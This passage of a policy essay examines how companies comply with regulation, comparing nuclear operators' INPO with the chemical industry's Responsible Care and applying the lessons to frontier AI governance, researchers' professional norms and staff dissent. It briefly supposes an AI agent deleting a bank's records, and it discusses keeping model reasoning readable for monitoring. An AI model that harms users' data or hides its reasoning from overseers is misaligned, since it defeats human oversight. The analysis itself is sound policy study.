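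New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The expected fine is $0.5 million, so R and L must make up the other $9.5 million. Making punishment certain would hardly help, since the company would still save $9 million by ignoring the rule.

Norms may matter more in Europe than this suggests, because the calculation assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine and can tell whether the company has complied. The Commission would easily notice a missing report, but it might not notice that a report left out most of what happened. If it had only one chance in 200 of discovering the omission, the expected fine would fall to about $7 million. R and L would then have to make up the remaining $3 million for the company to pay for a full investigation. Norms therefore probably matter most where compliance is hardest for outsiders to check.

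Rules that delay a release also change the financial case for complying. The maximum fine, three percent of annual turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. If a company had an even chance of receiving that fine and faced no other consequence, it would gain by breaking a rule that cost it more than five and a half days' revenue. But the Commission can also take a model off the market, which could cost far more than any fine.

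The condition can be made to fit any outcome, because somebody can say that L was large if the company reports and small if it doesn't. To test the idea, a researcher has to measure L separately, for instance by asking managers what they think of a rule and then checking whether they follow it. L also varies within a company. Its engineers may feel bound by a rule even if its finance director treats the penalty for breaking it as a business expense.

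### What researchers have measured

In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) tested what made Danish farmers follow environmental rules. They compared calculated motives, such as the fear of a penalty, with normative motives (a sense of duty) and social motives (other people's opinion). The normative and social motives were as influential as the calculated ones. In terms of the condition, this loosely means that R and L matter about as much as the fine, at least for farmers.

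That is probably the best general evidence that norms themselves affect compliance, but it doesn't show whether people follow a rule because they approve of it or approve of it because it is easy to follow. A farmer who finds a rule about manure cheap to follow may approve of it more readily, and would then appear in the data to be complying out of duty.

Winter and May also found that farmers' awareness of the rules was critical to compliance. A frontier developer has lawyers to read the rules, so it is more likely to be unaware of what its own systems have done, as in the Medicare case. Formal inspections helped up to a point, which counts against Bardach and Kagan's worry about going by the book. But coercion by inspectors could backfire, which supports their worry and is one argument for an enforcement pyramid, where regulators begin with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. In a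 companion study, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, May and Winter (1999) found that the enforcement agency's choices mattered more than the individual inspector's style. American evidence on duty is similar. In *Compliance Motivations*, May (2004) examined homebuilders' reasons for following building codes and stressed the importance of good intentions and a sense of obligation.

Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing homes is closer to a real test, because inspectors measured compliance and the researchers followed the same homes over time. In 1987 the federal government moved to take over inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Teams of at least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in a home, rated it on every standard and then discussed the ratings with the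 staff. Most homes had a second inspection 18 to 20 months later.

Makkai and Braithwaite asked the directors of the homes how fairly the inspectors had treated them, and how likely and how severe they considered each of five sanctions, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding. The inspectors reported how often they used praise. For 192 homes, the researchers then estimated which of these factors were associated with a better score at the second inspection, controlling for the score at the first.

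Neither overall fairness nor fear of sanctions, the factors behind the two big theories, had an association with compliance distinguishable from zero. Each extra point of fairness, on a ten-point scale, was associated with 0.15 more standards met (standard error 0.20), and the estimate for fear of sanctions was 0.01 (standard error 0.02). The fairness estimate is imprecise enough to allow for an effect of about half a standard per point. Praise had a clearer association, at 0.62 more standards met per point (standard error 0.19). Praise from a team one standard deviation above average was associated with meeting about one and a half more of the 31 standards.

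The researchers split fairness into six parts, and one of them did predict improvement. This was the directors' sense that they had some control over the process, because the inspectors let them speak and took notice. As an example of control, an inspector in New Jersey said that homes there rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions because they could end it themselves by fixing the fault.

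The finding about control is plausible, but the researchers asked directors about it after the second inspection, so directors whose homes had improved may have remembered the inspectors more kindly. Makkai and Braithwaite call for experiments to test which factor causes the other. They also consider whether directors who had more say persuaded inspectors to give them higher ratings. This is less likely because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed closely.

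The directors did like the system more when it treated them fairly. Their satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with overall fairness, but at most 0.15 with the ratings they received. A regulator could therefore keep companies content without improving compliance, so it should be careful about taking good relations as proof that its approach works.

The study's main limitation for understanding differences in norms is that the directors and inspectors hardly disagreed. The directors accepted an average of 28.5 of their 31 ratings, and 42 percent accepted every one. The study therefore provides little evidence about how fairness or fines would work where a company and its regulator disagree about what counts as safe. The homes were also small, and the person who met the inspectors ran the home. At a frontier developer, the lawyer who deals with the regulator may feel fairly treated, but the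 executive who decides on a release may never have met an official.

### The nearest evidence from AI companies

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 people at 20 young American start-ups. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the firms were tiny compared with a frontier developer, so they are best read as history. But they are rare in recording the same group's views on both a kind of rule they liked and a kind they disliked.

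Most of the entrepreneurs approved of privacy law and the values behind it, such as personal autonomy. Some had adopted protective practices before any strict law applied to them. Those who discussed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical AI products in the United States, were much less happy with it. They agreed that patients need protection from harmful products, but they found the approval process burdensome and in some cases unscientific. Some looked for loopholes or worked in grey areas of the law.

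Winecoff and Watkins think this contrast supports the idea that companies absorb a rule more fully when it matches their values. They also give a rival explanation. Privacy rules are likely to apply to everyone in the same way, while FDA approval varies from case to case and takes more money and expertise.

The interviews contain evidence for both. One entrepreneur said that the agency asked for relatively little data but that getting it was expensive. Another would have started the approval process as soon as possible if it had cost less, which sounds like a high C rather than a disagreement over norms. A third worked for a company that had moved away from products she believed could save lives, partly because of the approval process. She objected to the expense, to a standard of proof she thought almost impossible to meet, and to an agency that was "obnoxiously hard on startups" while it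 had existing relationships with large drug companies. Her complaints concern cost, content and fairness, and we can't tell from an interview which of them would have been enough on its own to cause resistance.

The law may have helped to create the entrepreneurs' enthusiasm for privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Practitioners in several European countries often traced their familiarity with responsible AI, and with privacy and security in particular, to the EU's data protection law. Privacy consistently came first in the four surveys that compared how practitioners ranked their concerns. If laws can shape norms in this way, a match between the two doesn't show that the norm came first and made the law easy to accept. Such an effect would also suggest that L can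 grow, and that engineers who resent a reporting deadline in its first year may think it ordinary some years later.

The review describes compliance with existing and expected law as a "powerful lever" for getting companies to invest in responsible AI, citing six studies. Employees who want money or staff for this work tell their managers about the legal risk, an argument that works especially well in companies that already have a strong legal department. They have to make a case because companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, according to more than 120 of the 161 studies. Deng and colleagues also warn that companies can respond to legal pressure by creating committees and documents without changing the product.

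Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people at 13 companies what had moved their employers to act on responsible AI. All of them mentioned bad publicity and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. One interviewee doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets". The companies feared even weak lawsuits because the court process could expose embarrassing documents, so legal penalties and damage to reputation often occur together.

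Some of these companies did more than the law required, but the interviewees gave strategic reasons for this, so it doesn't necessarily show that the companies shared the regulator's norms. One company followed stricter standards because the law might tighten later. Another interviewee argued that voluntary work could prevent harsher rules, so a company can exceed the current rules in order to limit oversight.

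Wang and colleagues also heard about rules that got in the way of their own purpose. A company that wants to check whether its system treats men and women equally needs to know people's gender, but the law may restrict collecting that information. One interviewee described collecting pronouns instead. The employee was trying to achieve what anti-discrimination law is for, even though the workaround looks like game-playing in Valerie Braithwaite's sense. An outsider who saw only the workaround would probably misjudge the company's norms.

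None of this work separates the effect of norms from the effect of cost. An entrepreneur who resents the price of approval may complain about bad science instead because that sounds more respectable. An employee who has to persuade a manager will talk about fines because they are persuasive, whatever the employee's own reasons are. Only two of the 161 studies in the review ran controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. The review also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies for future study, so even the finding about legal risk comes mostly from other kinds of firm.

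A better comparison would keep the cost and the penalty the same and vary only how far the company agrees with the rule. Comparing how a developer treats similar duties in Europe and New York doesn't fully do this. Once the developer has investigated an incident for the European Commission, it can send the same findings to New York with little extra work, so reporting there would show little about whether it agrees with the rule. How quickly it reports would be more informative. If Europe allows 15 days and the developer still hurries to send New York a full report within that state's 72-hour deadline, and the public never sees the report, neither the fine nor concern for its reputation explains the speed very well.

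## When has industry self-regulation worked?

American nuclear operators submit to inspections by their own industry that go further than the government's. American chemical companies also signed up to an industry code, but their plants reduced pollution no faster than those of companies that hadn't signed, and possibly more slowly. Both schemes began after a disaster, and in both the companies wrote the rules themselves. The chemical companies' record therefore suggests that agreement on norms is not enough to produce compliance.

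### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In response, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, alongside the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

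INPO monitors operating data from each plant and periodically sends in a team, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities, before rating the plant. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of its member companies at a yearly meeting. The head of a badly run utility therefore has to face other executives whose businesses that utility is endangering. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

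Poor practice can also cost a utility money before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO's close links to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The utilities it insures also own it, so they in effect pay for each other's accidents. Insurers also consult INPO's recommended practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

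The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, after which the NRC made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that INPO also got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by giving the NRC damaging information. Members know that this could happen to them, which presumably makes them take INPO inspectors' suggestions seriously.

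*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, describes a surprising success. Operators accepted their peers' judgement mainly because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them, which is what the title refers to. Rees also thought the industry's circumstances helped. As King and Lenox summarise him, there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

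Nuclear plant operators accepted a kind of scrutiny from their peers that they had resisted from the government. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned research on how to assess plant management after Three Mile Island, but the industry resisted such "intrusive" inspections, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body. The NRC also had doubts, since it had long believed that it should regulate plants and leave people to the companies.

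A utility that cared only about profit might also have preferred INPO to the NRC, so this preference is weaker evidence than it looks that companies care who oversees them as well as how burdensome the oversight is. INPO's ratings are confidential, so they don't end up in newspapers or lawsuits, and its advice is worth money. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998, which Camacho cites, modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

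Nobody can measure precisely how much INPO improved safety. All the utilities joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules during the same years. The case for INPO's success rests on a plausible mechanism, a good record since 1979 and the opinion of people who know the industry.

### The reactor start-ups that haven't joined

In April 2026 Camacho reported that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four didn't say whether they would.

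An adviser to Aalo said that INPO had built its model around large reactors, and that it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small ones. He added that Aalo would keep using INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said more bluntly that businesses question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit, and that newcomers who haven't seen INPO's benefits tend to regard it as red tape.

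Camacho writes that some of the start-ups have a different safety culture from the established operators, but the objections to joining INPO that he reports are mostly about fit, timing and cost. A company that hasn't built its reactor yet has no shutdowns for INPO to prevent, so for now it would get little for its membership fees. If it later had an accident, the established utilities would be harmed too. The NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections, which Nieh has justified by pointing to the industry's robust safety culture. If the start-ups don't join INPO, that justification will be weaker for them than for the established operators, even though they have the least experience.

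### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

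Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

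King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and checked whether it emitted more or less than predicted.

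Members were dirtier than non-members in the same branch of the industry, and they improved more slowly relative to their branch. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, found no significant effect in either direction. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised falling pollution. But improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

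King and Lenox attribute Responsible Care's dirty membership partly to adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. If any restaurant could display a badge by promising to keep a clean kitchen, and no inspector ever checked, the owner of a filthy kitchen would have the most to gain from it. Diners who can't see into kitchens would soon learn nothing from the badge, and clean restaurants would then have little reason to spend money on living up to it. Responsible Care offered polluters similar cover, because after an accident a member could say that it had followed accepted practice.

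Other explanations are possible. Large, well-known chemical companies also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

The comparison is also difficult because companies chose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. If local pressure in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, for example, its Louisiana plant became a member for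 reasons unrelated to conditions there. Any change in that plant's pollution is then more likely to be an effect of the programme.

"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of average cuts.

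The method assumes that pressure on a company's plants in New Jersey affects its plants in Louisiana only through membership in the programme. If Dow responded to that pressure by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution there to the programme. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the measure. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found that members did no better on average, with pollution increases of 7 to 9 percent in several versions of the analysis. The evidence that the programme didn't reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it raised pollution by a sixth.

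The industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. In 2005, Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all members, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Both evaluations cover the years before these changes, so their results apply to Responsible Care without outside verification.

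Researchers disagree about whether voluntary environmental programmes generally work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a programme that reduces penalties for companies that agree to look for and report their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined facilities that joined. On average, they had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But both effects showed up clearly only at facilities that already had clean records. The agency seems to have been able to tell which facilities it could trust, since it didn't noticeably reduce its inspections of the others.

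Toffel and Short argue that a promise shows outsiders which companies are serious only if careless companies would lose too much by making it. A company takes a real risk when it admits a violation to the regulator, but almost none when it signs a code of conduct. By this reasoning, a regulator that attracts members to a voluntary scheme by asking as little of them as possible also makes membership less informative.

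Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep a promise made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their promise.

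These results suggest that companies are most likely to keep a promise to police themselves when they made it voluntarily and the state is clearly watching. This fits the view that norms and enforcement support each other, but it could also mean that companies volunteer for things they already intended to do. In either case, self-policing works worst for the companies that most need policing, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

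### What separated the two schemes

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared damage | An accident at one plant threatens all nuclear operators | Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation |
| Few members | Only the utilities that own nuclear plants | About 180 firms |
| Measurable performance | Peers inspect and rate each plant | Companies assess themselves, with no targets for results |
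| Sanction | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives; a report to the NRC | Expulsion, never used |
| State threat | The NRC can shut a plant | No agency stands behind the codes |
| Competition | Limited by utility regulation | Ordinary market competition |

Shared damage helps explain why both industries set up a scheme, but not why only one scheme seems to have worked. Data alone was not enough either. The Toxic Release Inventory made chemical pollution unusually easy to measure, but Responsible Care didn't use it to hold members to a target.

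The remaining differences all favour INPO, so two cases can't show which mattered most. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out how a company is performing and have no stake in protecting it. Short and Toffel's results, which come from many facilities rather than two industries, support them on the value of a watchful regulator.

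In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise and resources to improve safety without burdening the companies excessively. They address five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators, so they don't expect industry to manage alone. But they chose two sectors in which industry bodies had been key to improving safety. Lessons from successes may describe what good schemes have in common, but they can't show whether failed schemes shared those features. Responsible Care also followed a disaster and had a detailed code and regular meetings of members.

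### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

The closest thing to INPO in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Developers use it to coordinate on safety practices, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counts this coordination as a form of self-regulation. The Forum can recommend practices and help members share information about threats. It has no publicly known power to inspect or fine a developer, rate its safety, or make it delay a model.

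The Forum's small membership helps it, since six companies can easily meet. But they don't include xAI or any Chinese developer, and an accident at a company outside the Forum could damage all six. INPO faces the same problem with the reactor start-ups.

Safety performance is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power or chemicals. INPO can count emergency shutdowns, and the chemical industry can weigh its emissions. AI companies have no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the company. Some of the technology for checking on companies already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor models in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits on them, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates,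 so a careless company could defeat a scheme that relied on them.

The Forum's most obvious sanction would be to expel a member, which would embarrass the company but not stop it from training models. Stronger sanctions could cause legal trouble. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties that companies in an industry can impose on each other, and competition authorities would probably look into an agreement among leading AI companies to hold back a rival's product. INPO passed information to a regulator that could act, the NRC. The Forum could in principle do the same with the European Commission, which can order a model off the market, but it would first need inspectors who knew what was happening inside its members' laboratories. The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI that the Forum could inform.

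*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models but could help build the infrastructure for formal rules. It has since done so, as state and EU laws have built on the companies' frameworks. A government can also approve and enforce rules that companies write themselves, which would add the penalties that the Forum lacks.

### Did AI companies keep their promises?

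In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met them.

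The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The commitment with the lowest average, 17 percent, was securing model weights. Only five of the sixteen companies scored above zero on it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These figures measure disclosure, so they may understate what the companies did. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a security team might have good reason not to describe its defences. Some commitments were a poor fit for some signatories. For example, a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few model weights of its own to protect. The assessment is also almost two years out of date.

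Even so, the low scores show a design flaw. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, and much of the wording was too vague for anyone to tell. As with Responsible Care before certification, a company that did nothing could call itself a signatory just like one that worked hard.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all of at least 60 percent. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the dirtier firms joined. The Forum may have helped its members improve, but they might have scored well without it because they are large frontier developers that have safety teams and routinely publish test results. Adverse selection may also be weaker in AI so far because the Forum is small and little known to the public, so joining would do little to hide a developer's poor safety practices.

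### Do AI companies gain from a rival's accident?

Nuclear operators cooperated because one company's accident hurt them all. A sceptic can object that AI is different, because customers who lose faith in one company's model can switch to another's within days. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank may well switch to a competing developer. That developer then has little reason to help prevent the next accident, and some reason to keep its best safety methods to itself.

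*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a severe AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. Many experts expect the worst AI accidents to be rare, catastrophic and heavily covered by the media, like Three Mile Island, and much of the public is already pessimistic about AI. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had this effect on nuclear power. It prompted Germany to phase out its reactors and halted a revival that many had expected in the United States, although no German or American company had run the plant.

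Whether an AI company gains or loses from a rival's accident depends on the size of the accident. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the market, and an accident drives all of one company's customers to the other four in equal numbers. Each of the four then has 25 percent of the market instead of 20, so it earns more than before unless the whole market shrinks by more than 20 percent. If only half of the customers leave, the other companies lose money once the market shrinks by more than about 11 percent. This invented example shows why a company could profit from a rival's minor accident but still fear a major one. Electricity customers in 1979 usually couldn't change utilities, so nuclear operators couldn't offset the damage from another operator's accident by gaining its customers.

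The reply is therefore convincing for catastrophes but weak for everyday incidents. That limits what the Forum can expect from its members, because everyday incidents are the ones companies could learn from before a catastrophe. INPO and Responsible Care both began only after disasters in their industries.

Fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't guarantee that companies will work on safety. King and Lenox point out that Responsible Care protected the chemical industry's reputation, and that a trade association can defend a reputation by changing what people think without changing what its members do. AI companies that feared a common backlash could start inspecting each other's laboratories, but advertising and lobbying would be cheaper and wouldn't upset any members.

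## Do AI researchers have professional norms that support outside scrutiny?

A professional norm is a duty that members of an occupation owe to the public or to their craft, and it can conflict with what an employer wants. The people who build and test AI models may feel bound by such norms. If so, some of them might welcome an inspector whom their managers would rather keep out.

### What makes a professional norm binding

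Doctors learn during their long training that they owe a duty to their patients, and a licensing body independent of their employer can end their careers if they breach it. In 1998 Britain's General Medical Council struck off John Roylance, who had run the hospital trust in Bristol where too many babies died after heart surgery. Roylance hadn't operated on any of them, but he was a doctor, and the Council held that he should have acted on the warnings he received. The Council would have had no power over a chief executive without a medical licence.

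Bristol also shows that the same independence that lets doctors defy managers can let them avoid scrutiny from colleagues. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, collected figures on the surgeons' results and raised concerns for years, but senior colleagues did little about them. He later took a job in Australia. In 2001, a public inquiry blamed a "club culture" among powerful insiders. It estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died at Bristol than would have died in a typical unit.

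Engineers have a similar duty, but it is harder to enforce. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first, and to notify an appropriate authority if somebody overrules them in a way that endangers life. But most American engineers have no licence that a state could revoke, because states generally exempt manufacturers' employees from needing one.

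In 1972 the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who doubted that its automatic train controls were safe. They had taken their concerns to a member of the board and an outside consultant. A few months later a control fault sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont station. The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that an engineer's contract should include an implied duty to protect the public. The engineers had weakened their case by at first denying to their managers that they were involved. The parties settled before the court ruled on the institute's argument, and the engineers didn't get their jobs back despite their profession's public support.

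### Scientists and safety officers at a university

Research scientists are a closer comparison for AI developers because they are used to deciding for themselves how to run an experiment. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied an American university that was introducing a new laboratory safety system under pressure from environmental regulators. They examined the gap between written rules and daily work. For instance, a rule may require a label on every bottle of waste, but a student halfway through an experiment may leave a label blank.

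Resistance came mainly from the scientists who ran the laboratories. They were used to a great deal of autonomy and tended to see the new system as bureaucracy. The university depended on them for its grants and reputation, so a safety officer couldn't simply order them to comply.

Laboratories followed the rules more closely where safety staff and coordinators accepted that practice would never match the rules exactly, and worked to keep deviations within a tolerable range. These staff visited laboratories and asked about problems outside their formal duties. They listened to several people's accounts of what had gone wrong and worked out an arrangement the laboratory could accept. Huising and Silbey call this "relational regulation". In a later study of laboratory safety specialists, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising found that specialists who did menial laboratory work themselves gained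 more authority over the scientists than those who delegated it.

The fieldwork took place at one institution, so it is better evidence of how cooperation develops than of how common it is. The safety officers worked for the university, and the scientists might have been less patient with a government inspector. The findings suggest that AI researchers may resist a distant office that sends questionnaires but cooperate with someone who understands their work and is there every week. That regular contact may also lead the officer to excuse too much.

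### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development lacked four things that help make medical ethics enforceable. Companies and governments were publishing many lists of ethical principles at the time, and he doubted that these lists would change much by themselves.

He first found that AI development lacks a common aim backed by a duty to put the client's interests first. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but the people an AI model might harm are often not the developer's customers. This is still largely true in 2026. OpenAI's leaders have written that their "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But no licensing body holds individual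 researchers to that commitment, and their contracts include enforceable duties to the company.

Mittelstadt also thought that AI lacked a professional history and the settled norms that come with one. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics for computing, but it may have little effect. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas and found that telling them to consider the code made no detectable difference to their answers.

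AI safety researchers have since developed at least one norm shared across rival companies. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets people check what a model is doing. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those who signed a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability to check models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some of them wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read.

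His third point was that AI had no proven methods for turning principles into practice. This point is weaker than it was in 2019, because developers now have capability tests, safety cases and systems for monitoring agents. But these methods are still not proven, partly because researchers seldom check each other's results. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie, who was proposing a new code of conduct to fix the problem, coded all the papers himself. Still, the result suggests that AI safety researchers more often acknowledge the limits of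 their work than arrange for someone else to test it.

The fourth missing element was legal and professional accountability, and the legal half has changed most. California and the EU now have binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's take effect in January. These rules apply to companies. Individual researchers are not licensed, so one who conceals a dangerous test result can be fired but may be working for a competitor a month later. No professional body has the power to protect researchers who refuse to conceal such results.

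Bristol's surgeons had everything on Mittelstadt's list, and outside scrutiny still failed for years, which is a reason not to read too much into his comparison. Unlicensed engineers can also have strong norms. A licence mainly changes the consequences of following or breaking a professional norm.

### What staff have asked for

AI company employees have repeatedly supported outsiders against their own management. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Former OpenAI staff later asked California's attorney general to intervene in the company's plan to become a for-profit business (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

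In a smaller case from 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so (Fortune, 2025). His post shows a senior employee publicly siding with people who wanted to regulate his employer, though it doesn't establish what OpenAI did, because he was speaking for himself about an allegation.

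The largest letter is "Pacing the Frontier", which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. More than 1,100 people had signed it when it was published in July 2026. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it had 1,386 signatories by September (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). She guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers.

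The signatories chose themselves, so the letter can't show what the other 90 percent think. Some of them may agree but fear for their careers, while others may think the letter is wrong or may never have read it. The letter also can't show whether support is growing, because names stay on a petition unless people ask to withdraw. The signatories' own views on oversight are uncertain too, because the letter concerns the pace of development. A researcher could want governments to slow the whole industry and still object to an inspector in the laboratory. The 2023 expert survey asked about oversight more directly, and laboratory staff strongly supported outside audits, but the sample was also far from random.

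### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company fired all three. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

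The company had been investigating a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing on the information. Greenblatt denies having been the source of any confidential information in the story.

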